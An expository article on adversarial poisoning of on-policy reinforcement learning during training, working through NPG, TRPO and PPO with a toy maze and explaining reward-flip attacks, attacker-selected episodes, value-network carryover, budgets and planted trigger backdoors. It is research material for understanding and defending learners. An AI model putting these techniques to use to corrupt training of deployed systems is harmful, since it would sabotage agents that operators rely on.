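# Adversarial corruption of on-policy reinforcement learning during training

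## What happens in on-policy training, and where can an attacker interfere?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner or agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In on-policy learning, each update uses only data that the current version of the behaviour has just collected. Training-time corruption, or poisoning, means deliberately altering what the learner observes or experiences during training. This changes how the learner updates its behaviour, which in turn changes the data it collects next.

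### A maze with one choice

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

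A mouse stands at a junction in a very small maze. If it goes right, it finds a crumb worth 2 and the episode ends. If it goes left, it finds nothing at first, but enters a corridor where it can only walk forward to a piece of cheese worth 10 at the end. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the mouse initially goes each way half the time.

The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Going right gives 2, and going left gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. These two numbers are also the action values $Q^\pi(s,a)$ at the junction: the expected return when the learner takes action $a$ first and follows its policy afterwards. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the policy makes the first choice as well, which here comes to 5.5. The advantage is the difference,

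$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

so left has an advantage of +3.5 and right of −3.5. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe it as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. The learner never sees this number. It has to estimate it from recorded rewards and states, and those are what an attacker can touch.

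### One iteration of the loop

An on-policy learner first runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the states, actions and rewards. It then estimates an advantage for every recorded action. For this it usually keeps a second neural network, $V$, that approximates the value function, and computes at each time step the residual $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which says how much better one step went than $V$ predicted. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues propose, adds up these residuals with shrinking weights:

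$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on $V$. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one actual reward and $V$ for the rest, which keeps noise low but introduces bias if $V$ is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, it uses all the rewards that followed, which is noisy but adds no bias even if $V$ is wrong. When $\lambda$ is above zero, a reward late in an episode enters the estimates for the actions before it, so altering one reward can change the credit assigned to many actions.

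The third step is the update. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, the usual policy-gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\right],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is the average over the batch. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more likely. The advantage decides whether to go along that direction or against it, and how strongly. Suppose the mouse has a single parameter and goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient factor is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Multiplied by advantages of +3.5 and −3.5, both kinds of episode pull $\theta$ upwards, and the average is 1.75.

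Finally, the learner discards the batch, because the old policy generated it, and runs the new policy to collect another. This discards any corrupted records too, but their effect remains in the new policy and the value network, which both carry over to the next round. If a bad batch leaves the mouse going right nine times in ten, only one episode in ten of the next batch will reach the cheese, so the learner will have little evidence to correct the mistake.

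### How large a step: NPG, TRPO and PPO

The plain gradient measures a step by how far the parameters move, which can be a poor guide to how far the behaviour moves. If the mouse goes left only once in a hundred times, the gradient at the junction drops from 1.75 to about 0.07, although left is still worth 7 more than right. The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the step in terms of the action probabilities instead. Write $u_t$ for the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ from the policy gradient. NPG uses the Fisher information matrix, the average of $u_t u_t^\top$ over the states and actions that the current policy produces,

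$$F(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\left[u_t\,u_t^\top\right],$$

which records how sensitive the action probabilities are to each direction in parameter space, and updates with

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\eta$ the step size. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, the resulting direction does not depend on how one parameterizes the policy. For the mouse, $F^{-1}\nabla J$ equals 7 whether it goes left half the time or almost never. There is a matching theoretical result: Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every state and action, NPG comes within a gap $g$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2 g)$ updates, however many states and actions there are.

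NPG has a second form that matters a good deal for attacks and defences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, write the update as a linear regression:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i \left(w^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i) - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\hat w,$$

with a cap on the length of $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $F\hat w = \hat g$, so without the cap the fitted vector is the natural gradient. In the maze, fitting the values 9 and 2 to the inputs +0.5 and −0.5 gives a slope of 7, as before. Anyone who knows how a few outliers can tilt a least-squares line will see the weak point.

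Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) sets the length of the step by an explicit limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, pose each update as a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta\; \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)}\hat A_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\right)\right] \le d_{KL}.$$

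The fraction compares how likely the new and the old policy are to take the recorded action. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they agree. The trust-region limit $d_{KL}$ caps the average divergence over the visited states. Schulman and colleagues derive the scheme from a lower bound on the new policy's true return. The bound guarantees that the return never falls if the learner subtracts a large enough penalty for the KL divergence. That penalty makes the steps tiny, so the practical algorithm uses the limit instead. The guarantee also assumes that the advantages are exact, so it doesn't cover estimation errors, which are what an attacker produces.

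TRPO solves its problem approximately. It treats the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic near the old parameters, which gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{KL}}{\hat g^\top F^{-1}\hat g}}\;F^{-1}\hat g,$$

followed by a line search that checks the result. This is the natural gradient with its length fixed in advance. Multiply every reward by ten and the step stays the same, because the size of $\hat g$ cancels; what an attacker has to change is the direction. At $d_{KL} = 0.01$, the value Schulman and colleagues used for their robot-control experiments, one update can take the mouse from going left 50% of the time to about 57%, or just as easily to 43%.

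Those experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most work on corruption also uses. In a MuJoCo task, the policy reads the positions and velocities of a simulated body and sets the torques at its joints. In the TRPO experiments, 10 numbers describe the swimmer, 12 the hopper and 18 the walker. The reward is mainly forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. NPG with a hand-tuned step size learned to swim but found no gait that moved the hopper or walker forward, while TRPO learned all three tasks.

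Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar restraint with less machinery. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms. Write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the probability ratio in TRPO's objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-c_{\text{clip}},\,1+c_{\text{clip}})\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

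by several passes of gradient ascent over the same batch. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-c_{\text{clip}}$ and $1+c_{\text{clip}}$, with $c_{\text{clip}} = 0.2$ as the usual choice. Once the mouse goes left 60% of the time, 1.2 times its old rate, the objective offers no reward for going further. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if the ratio has drifted far in the direction that the advantage counts as worse, the sample still pulls it back.

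Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes but sets no hard limit on them. In one experiment on Hopper, the clipped objective for the first update peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02. Even with uncorrupted data, this restraint matters a great deal. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 over seven MuJoCo tasks with $c_{\text{clip}} = 0.2$. With no clipping or penalty, it averaged −0.39, mostly because it did very badly on HalfCheetah.

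### The places an attacker can alter

An attacker can change four parts of this loop: the rewards, the states the learner observes, the actions it takes, and the transitions between states. For each one, the attacker can falsify the record of an episode or interfere with the episode itself.

| What changes | In the recorded data | In the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The log gives the crumb as 12 instead of 2 | Someone puts more food on the right during training |
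| Observed state | The log shows the junction when the mouse was in the corridor | Someone repaints the junction to look like the corridor |
| Action | The log shows "right" although the mouse went left | The mouse chooses right and something pushes it left |
| Transition | The log shows left leading to a dead end | Someone moves a wall, so that left does lead to a dead end |

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates the first three targets with a recommendation system, where the user is the state, the recommended item is the action and the click is the reward. An attacker can fake a click, raise a teenager's recorded age, or add an extra item to the list. In other systems, transitions can be the natural target. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example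 of a stock-keeping system, whose next state depends on supply and demand in a market that others can influence. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts the targets in much the same way (environment, observations, rewards, actions) and adds the policy itself.

The two columns of the table differ in what the learner could detect. A falsified log disagrees with what happened, and the learner can easily catch false entries for its actions because it chose those actions itself. If the attacker changes the environment instead, the log is accurate, so there is no discrepancy to find. In another mouse example from Sun and colleagues, someone adds a second piece of cheese to the training maze and removes it after training, but the mouse still goes looking for it. They consider this kind of attack more powerful and harder to defend against.

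For actions, though, the two routes have the same effect on the learner. Suppose the mouse goes left and reaches the cheese, and the attacker writes "right" in the log. The learner then credits the cheese to going right, just as it would if the mouse had chosen right and a shove had sent it left. Sun and colleagues show that every change to a logged action has an equivalent change to the executed action, provided the policy gives every action some probability. Changing the executed action is the greater concern because a check of the log wouldn't reveal it.

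Corruption during training changes the policy's parameters, so the corrupted behaviour remains after the attacker leaves. A test-time attack instead manipulates a finished policy, typically by slightly altering its inputs. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the policy behaves normally again once the interference stops.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at a particular behaviour, the target policy. Sun and colleagues express the attacker's loss as a distance between the learned policy and that target. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the learner's true return, which the attacker wants as low as possible. The untargeted aim is trivial in the maze, where going right is the worse choice. With an unfamiliar robot, it is usually harder than a targeted aim, because the attacker must first learn what the worst behaviour is and then lead the learner there.

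Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the learner's model and parameters and a black-box attacker does not, but these labels don't cover knowledge of the environment. The white-box attacker of Sun and colleagues can copy the learner's policy at every iteration but does not know the MDP. Their black-box attacker sees only the data passing between learner and environment, but it also knows which algorithm the learner runs, such as PPO, so the term is used fairly loosely. Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the original rewards and transition probabilities exactly, but not the learner's algorithm or internal parameters. (Their learners aim for a high average reward per step and are not policy-gradient methods.) Zhang and colleagues defend against the strongest attacker of these. It knows the MDP, the learning algorithm and the whole history, sees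 each true reward and next state as they arise, and may replace them with anything in a limited share of the episodes.

### Why this is unlike poisoning a fixed dataset

Most of an on-policy learner's data do not exist when training begins, so an attacker cannot study the complete training set and make the best set of changes in advance, as is often possible in ordinary supervised learning. At each iteration the attacker can alter only the current batch, and later batches depend on the resulting policy. Each alteration therefore affects both the current update and everything the learner sees later. The second effect does not arise in supervised learning, even when the learner takes its examples one at a time, because those examples do not depend on what it has learned.

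The samples within an episode also depend on one another, so an attack that looks sensible can backfire. An attacker who wants the mouse to do badly might compare only immediate rewards. Moving right gives a reward of 2 and moving left gives none, so the attacker steers the mouse left, which takes it to the cheese. Sun and colleagues give a longer version of this example, and in their experiments an attacker who perturbed rewards at random sometimes helped the learner.

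Looking further ahead would avoid the mistake, but the attacker would need to know where each action leads. An attacker may know this for a small maze, but for a simulated robot or a financial market the transition probabilities are typically unknown or too complicated to write down. Running separate trials to estimate them may take too many resources, so the attacker has to learn about the environment from the victim's own episodes. Sun and colleagues conclude that the same power and budget may do more damage to a reinforcement learner than to a supervised one, but that steering the damage towards a specific goal is harder.

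## How can a few corrupted episodes turn a policy update around?

The most direct way to steer an on-policy learner is to reverse the direction of its updates. An attacker who controls one episode in a hundred can try this by recording very large false rewards. The NPG update is a least-squares fit, so a single extreme value can move it as far as the attacker likes. Success depends a good deal on the batch size and on the rule that turns the fitted direction into a step.

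### One extreme value in a least-squares fit

Write $u_i$ for the gradient factor of the $i$-th recorded action and $y_i$ for the return that the regression tries to match. Leaving aside the cap on the length of $w$, the NPG regression has the solution

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_i u_i u_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_i u_i\, y_i .$$

The least-squares solution is linear in the returns. If an attacker adds $c$ to one return $y_j$, the solution moves by $c\,(\sum_i u_i u_i^\top)^{-1}u_j$, so the movement grows in proportion to $c$, without limit.

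In a batch of 100 episodes where the mouse goes each way 50 times, the fitted slope is 7, as before. Changing the return of one left-going episode from 9 to −341 reduces the slope to zero. Any lower return makes the slope negative, and the mouse learns to go right even though the other 99 records are correct. Capping the length of $\hat w$ would shorten this step but wouldn't correct its sign. Agarwal and colleagues fit advantages instead of returns, which doesn't help either, because subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't shrink the false change.

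A neural network has too few parameters to adjust the policy separately for every state and action. *Advanced Policies* (2020) describes the NPG direction as a projection of the ideal policy change onto the changes the parameters can express. An extreme return in one state will therefore also shift behaviour in other states with similar gradient factors.

### The reward-flip attack

Zhang and colleagues built their test attack on this weakness. If a step $g$ improves the policy, then $-g$ should make it worse, so they reverse the sign of every reward in a corrupted episode and multiply it by a constant $m$. The return $y$ becomes $-my$. If the attacker does this to a randomly chosen fraction ε of the episodes, the mean return in the regression becomes

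$$(1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(-m y) = y\,\big(1-\varepsilon(1+m)\big).$$

Because the solution is linear in the returns, the expected direction shrinks by the same factor. It reverses only when $m > 1/\varepsilon - 1$. The mean square of the returns, meanwhile, grows by $(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon m^2$. For ε = 0.01 this gives:

| Flip multiplier $m$ | Mean return | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
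| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 3.55 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 41.95 |
| 99 | 0 | 99.00 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 100.99 |

At $m = 64$, the average update still points the right way, at about a third of its strength, but updates scatter very widely around it. If noise already outweighs the signal in a single episode, the learner would need roughly 340 times as many episodes to be equally sure of the direction (42 divided by 0.35 squared). Noise is a problem for these methods even without an attacker. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* that gradient estimates have high variance over long episodes, and that the error from small batches can invalidate the argument that TRPO improves steadily.

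The formula also averages over which episodes the attacker happens to pick. In the batch of 100, flipping a left-going episode at $m = 64$ reverses the update, giving a slope of −4.7. Flipping a right-going one gives 9.6, so the mouse learns to go left faster than it would have without the attack. The average of the two is 2.45, or 0.35 times 7, as the formula predicts. An attacker who flips only left-going episodes needs an $m$ of about 38, rather than one above 99. Some recent attacks select this way. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), an agent controls a wireless network, and the attacker inverts or shrinks its reward only while its recent rewards are high. That agent learns off-policy, using Q-learning, but the selection rule would work just as well in the maze.

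### One batch at a time

The learner computes each update from one batch, not from the average of all its training data, and a batch contains a whole number of corrupted episodes. If each episode independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a batch of 20 has no corrupted episodes with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, and a batch of 100 with probability 0.37.

With $k$ corrupted episodes among $n$, the expected update direction in that batch is multiplied by $1 - k(1+m)/n$. At $m = 64$, one flipped episode in a batch of 20 makes this factor −2.25, reversing the update. One in a batch of 100 leaves it at 0.35. Two would bring it below zero, which happens in about a quarter of such batches. Small batches are therefore corrupted less often than large ones, but each corrupted episode has a larger effect because there is less clean data to dilute it.

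Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 time steps per batch. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch holds 25 episodes. There is a 78% chance that none is corrupted, but if one is, the expected update is multiplied by −1.6. In Hopper, an episode ends when the body falls, so an unskilled policy produces many short episodes. If each lasts 100 steps, a batch holds 250 episodes. The chance that none is corrupted is then only 8%, but it takes four corrupted episodes to reverse the expected direction of the update.

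In experiments with ε = 0.01, published in 2021, TRPO failed on every task at $m = 64$, the largest value in the attack's tuning list. In a HalfCheetah run at $m = 100$, the agent learned to run backwards. On Humanoid, multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 did little harm.

The results at small multipliers fit the arithmetic well, since these multipliers barely change the mean or the scatter. The direction of the backward run at $m = 100$ also fits, because the recorded reward averaged over all episodes is −0.01 times the true one, which makes running backwards the better policy on the corrupted data. That preference is very faint, though, while the mean square increases a hundredfold. The complete failure at $m = 64$ is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that the flipped returns reverse the fitted direction in expectation, but at ε = 0.01 that is true only when $m$ is above 99.

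Updates from individual batches can still reverse below that value. The attacker's allowance covers the whole training run, so the attacker can distribute the corrupted episodes among batches in any way. With 25 episodes per batch, a 1% allowance is enough to corrupt at most one batch in four, so at least three quarters of the HalfCheetah updates must have used clean records. For the attack to succeed, either each corrupted update had to do more harm than three clean ones could repair, or some of the corruption had to carry over into the clean batches.

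### What a trust region does to a reversed direction

TRPO's step rule makes it unlikely that the bad updates won simply by being longer. Near the old parameters, TRPO looks for the change $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\; \hat g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\, x^\top F x \le d_{KL}.$$

At the solution, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $\hat g = \mu F x$ for some $\mu > 0$, and $x = F^{-1}\hat g/\mu$. The best step reaches the KL limit exactly, so substituting $x$ into the constraint gives $\mu = \sqrt{\hat g^\top F^{-1}\hat g/(2d_{KL})}$, which yields the TRPO step described earlier. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) treats TRPO as NPG with an adaptive step size. If an attacker multiplies $\hat g$ by 0.35, $\mu$ shrinks by the same factor and $x$ doesn't change. If the attacker multiplies it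 by −0.01, $x$ reverses and keeps its full length, because the trust region limits how far the policy moves but not the direction.

Under plain NPG, an attacker can make a single corrupted batch undo any number of clean updates by raising $m$. TRPO limits this damage because a corrupted batch produces one step of the usual length, however large $m$ is. But TRPO also takes a full-length step when the estimated gradient is weak or mostly noise.

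The other parts of the update don't restore the direction. The matrix $F$ depends on the visited states and the policy, so a false reward doesn't change it. $F^{-1}$ can't turn the step around either, because natural and ordinary gradients never differ by more than 90 degrees, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that TRPO needs a final line search because the approximate solution may break the KL limit or fail to improve the objective. The search shortens the step until it meets the limit and improves the objective, halving it up to ten times in the settings of Zhang and colleagues. But the search computes the objective from the same corrupted advantages, so a step that makes the policy worse can pass.

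### How many updates a complete change takes

If the trust region can't prevent a reversal, it should at least slow one down. Total variation measures how different two policies are in a given state, as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents TRPO's KL limit as a way of enforcing a limit on total variation, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

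$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}} .$$

At $d_{KL} = 0.01$ this allows a change of about 0.07 per update. Completely replacing one action with another is a change of 1, so it takes at least 15 updates. The TRPO paper uses the looser bound $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, which would give 10. Probabilities near 0 and 1 move more slowly than those in the middle, so an attacker would need about 20 consecutive updates to take the mouse from going left 99% of the time to 1%.

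That count assumes that the limit holds at the junction itself, which TRPO doesn't ensure. Its theory calls for a limit in every state, but Schulman and colleagues found so many constraints impractical and limited the average over visited states instead. They could run the per-state version only on a small task, balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. They didn't test it against an attacker, who would have a reason to exploit the difference.

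Suppose the corridor is so long that the junction accounts for one time step in a hundred. If behaviour elsewhere stays the same, the limit of 0.01 on average divergence allows a divergence of 1 at the junction, which is enough to cut the mouse's probability of turning left from 50% to 3.5% in a single update. States missing from the batch don't count towards the measured average. Shared parameters tend to change behaviour in many states together, so how far an attacker can concentrate the change in one state depends on the network.

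There is a formal guarantee for the average limit, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved, but it is too loose to help here. In the form that Queeney and colleagues give, the true return may fall short of TRPO's predicted improvement by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{d_{KL}},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. At $\gamma = 0.995$ and $d_{KL} = 0.01$, the settings of Zhang and colleagues, that is about 5,600 times $A_{\max}$.

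Later evidence fits the idea that TRPO slows an attack without stopping it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) used the same poisoning budgets to plant a behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger in PPO and TRPO policies for a small wheeled robot. The attacks generally succeeded less often against TRPO, but the method still worked against it.

### Clipping and normalisation in PPO

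PPO clips each sample separately. Clipping has no effect at the start of an update, before the policy has moved, because the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there, as Schulman and colleagues note in the PPO paper. A false advantage 64 times too large therefore makes that sample's initial gradient 64 times too large. If the false advantage is negative, the sample stops contributing to the gradient once the recorded action has lost a fifth of its probability, because the ratio of new to old probability has then reached the clipping limit of 0.8.

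The mouse again starts with a 50% probability of going left, and the attacker has flipped one left-going episode at $m = 64$ in a batch of 20. The false sample lowers that probability to 40%, where its gradient vanishes. The clean samples still have nonzero gradients, which keep the probability from falling further. The table compares this result with those of TRPO and of NPG at a step size of 0.1.

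| Method | Goes left after a clean batch | Goes left after the corrupted batch |
|---|---|---|
| NPG, $\eta = 0.1$ | 67% | 0.6% |
| TRPO, $d_{KL} = 0.01$ | 57% | 43% |
| PPO, $c_{\text{clip}} = 0.2$ | 60% | 40% |

All three move the wrong way, but only NPG loses nearly everything at once. The PPO figures are idealised. They assume enough passes to reach the clipping point and steps small enough not to jump past it. A very large false gradient can make the optimiser jump past that point. PPO also commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This limits the bad step itself, but the large gradient stays in the average for some time and makes the following clean steps smaller.

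Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. On a clean batch, the mouse's advantages of +3.5 and −3.5 become +1 and −1. In the corrupted batch, the false left-going episode has an advantage of −581.5, which becomes about −4.4. Normalisation limits the outlier because, however large $m$ is, one value among 20 can't fall below $-\sqrt{19}$, or about −4.4.

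It also squeezes the clean data. The clean left-going episodes now get +0.26 and the clean right-going ones +0.20. Going right looks better than average, and the difference between the two actions has shrunk from 2 to about 0.05. The resulting gradient is −0.10, compared with +0.50 for a clean batch. Without normalisation it would have been −12.9 compared with +1.75. The update is a good deal weaker than before, but it still points the wrong way. (TRPO gains nothing from dividing by the standard deviation, because its step ignores scale anyway.)

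### How a clean batch can inherit the corruption

None of this explains how an attacker who corrupts episodes in one batch out of four could defeat TRPO, but the value network might, because it carries over from one batch to the next. Learners usually train it by least squares on recorded returns, so it has the same weakness as the NPG regression.

Suppose the value network fits the mouse's corrupted batch exactly. Nine episodes reached the cheese and recorded a reward of 10, and one recorded −640, so the network values the corridor at −55. At the junction it predicts −23.75. The next batch is entirely clean. At $\lambda = 0$, going left gets an advantage estimate of

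$$0 + 0.9\times(-55) - (-23.75) = -25.75,$$

while going right gets $2 + 23.75 = +25.75$. True records now teach the mouse to avoid the cheese. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimates are 32.75 for left and 25.75 for right. The gap is the correct 7, but both numbers are far too high, so the learner reinforces whatever it happened to do and the updates become noisy.

Practical settings lie close to $\lambda = 1$, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. If $e(s)$ is the network's error in state $s$, the error in the advantage estimate is

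$$-e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The first term adds only noise because it doesn't depend on the action. The sum does depend on the action, because different actions lead to different later states. At $\lambda = 0.97$, the mouse's gap falls modestly, from 7 to 5.2, but the mouse's corridor has only one later state. At the values Zhang and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.97$, the weights in a long episode add up to 0.86. If the network now assigns very low values to states in which the body runs fast, clean batches can push the policy away from running.

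In practice, a learner takes only a few gradient steps on the value network per batch, so the network learns only part of the false return, but it may also take several batches to unlearn it. If the policy and value networks share layers, the attack can also affect the policy more directly. The combined loss in the PPO paper includes the squared value error, and a false return of −576 makes that term so large that it can dominate the changes to the shared layers.

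This would explain a failure at $m = 64$, but it remains a hypothesis. Corrupting only the policy's data in one run and only the value network's data in another would show how much each contributes. Filtered policy gradient (FPG), the defence Zhang and colleagues propose, passes only filtered data to both the policy and the value network, so its success doesn't distinguish their contributions.

### How the corrupted policy changes the next batch

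A corrupted update can also affect later ones, because the changed policy collects the data for them. Even a step within the trust region can change those data considerably. In an appendix to the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compare two policies that choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ in each state. After $t$ steps, the chance that their choices have differed at least once is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. With $\alpha = 0.07$, the Pinsker figure, this bound is about 52% after 10 steps and 97% after 50. The MuJoCo episodes in that paper ran for up to 1,000 steps. TRPO's objective doesn't account for this shift, because it weights states by how often the old policy visited them.

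How quickly the learner can recover depends on what its new data contain. After the corrupted TRPO update, the mouse still goes left 43% of the time, so eight or nine of the next 20 episodes reach the cheese and can correct the mistake. After the corrupted NPG update, it goes left only 0.6% of the time. About nine in ten batches of 20 will contain no left-going episode, so an attacker could leave this learner alone for quite a while.

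The effect of the next flipped episode also depends on the policy's current behaviour. All rewards in the maze are positive, so a flip always punishes what the mouse did. Once the mouse has learned to go right, a randomly flipped episode will usually push it back to the left. In HalfCheetah, running backwards earns negative rewards, which a flip turns into large positive ones. The attack then directly reinforces running backwards, which may partly explain why the policy at $m = 100$ settled on it.

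The hopper in the TRPO experiments received a bonus of 1 for every step before it fell. Flipping its sign turns the bonus into a penalty, which the hopper can escape by falling sooner. If the hopper falls after a few dozen steps, its next batches contain mostly starts and falls, with hardly any hopping from which it could relearn the gait.

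## What do attack budgets and tolerance parameters control?

The reward-flip attack has two settings, the contaminated fraction ε and the flip multiplier $m$. Only ε is a budget, so an attacker limited to 1% of episodes can still set $m$ as high as they like. Budgets in other attacks may cap how much the attacker can change a single reward, a batch or the whole run. Tolerances set how close to a goal counts as reaching it, or how much deviation a learner accepts. Papers often call an attack small because one of these numbers is small, but other parts of the attack may still be unlimited.

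### Limits on how often the attacker acts

The contaminated fraction ε is the share of training episodes the attacker may alter. Zhang and colleagues set no limit on how much the attacker can change each of these episodes. ε also doesn't limit the share of corrupted episodes in any single batch. If ε is 1%, the attacker could alter every episode in the first 1% of training.

The attack count $C$ is the number of updates the attacker may corrupt, out of $K$ in total. It too limits only frequency, and the amount of data it covers depends on the learner. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, PPO made 1,000 updates, one after each episode, so $C = 100$ would mean 100 altered episodes and ε = 10%. They also attacked A2C, another policy-gradient method, which ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel and updated after every five steps in each. A2C also made 1,000 updates, so $C = 100$ again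 covers a tenth of the data. But if the attacker corrupts every tenth update, any episode of at least 50 steps contains some false data, and ε can approach 100%.

A third way to measure frequency is to count time steps. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define the attacker's cost as the number of steps at which the attacker replaces the learner's action. The replacement can be any action, and a small change counts as much as a complete reversal.

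Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, also use a share of steps, but treat it as a fixed probability that the learner receives the attacker's reward instead of the true one at each step. This is a test-time attack, because their learner adapts by reading a record of past interactions without changing its parameters. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues instead picks which episodes to corrupt after seeing what the learner does. In the maze, choosing episodes this way cut the flip multiplier the attacker needed from above 99 to about 38.

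### Limits on how much the attacker changes

The per-step bound Δ is the most an attacker can change the reward at one time step. It does not limit how many steps the attacker can corrupt, so small changes can add up. If the attacker changes every reward by Δ, the discounted return can change by up to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 for Δ = 1 and γ = 0.995.

Whether a given Δ is large depends on the task's rewards. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Δ = 3 on MountainCar and Δ = 50 on HalfCheetah, where the uncorrupted rewards are higher. Their main experiments used off-policy learners, but the budgets mean the same for on-policy ones.

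Attack power $p$ is the largest total change allowed to the data of one update. For rewards, Sun and colleagues measure it as a root mean square over the $N$ steps in the batch,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\check r_t - r_t\right)^2}\;\le\; p,$$

where $\check r_t$ is the false reward. This limits frequency and size together and lets the attacker trade one for the other. With 1,000 steps and $p = 0.1$, the attacker can change every reward by 0.1, or change a single reward by 3.2 and leave the rest alone. The allowance starts afresh with each update, so $p$ limits the whole run only in combination with $C$.

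For states and actions, Sun and colleagues give a different formula, the sum of the individual changes divided by $\sqrt N$. Shifting all 1,000 states by 0.1 then requires a power of 3.2, not 0.1. For discrete actions, the sum is the number of altered actions. They write that a power of 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but the printed formula allows only one flip in a 100-step batch and none in an 80-step batch. Their example would be right if they divided by $N$. A value of $p$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the kind of data.

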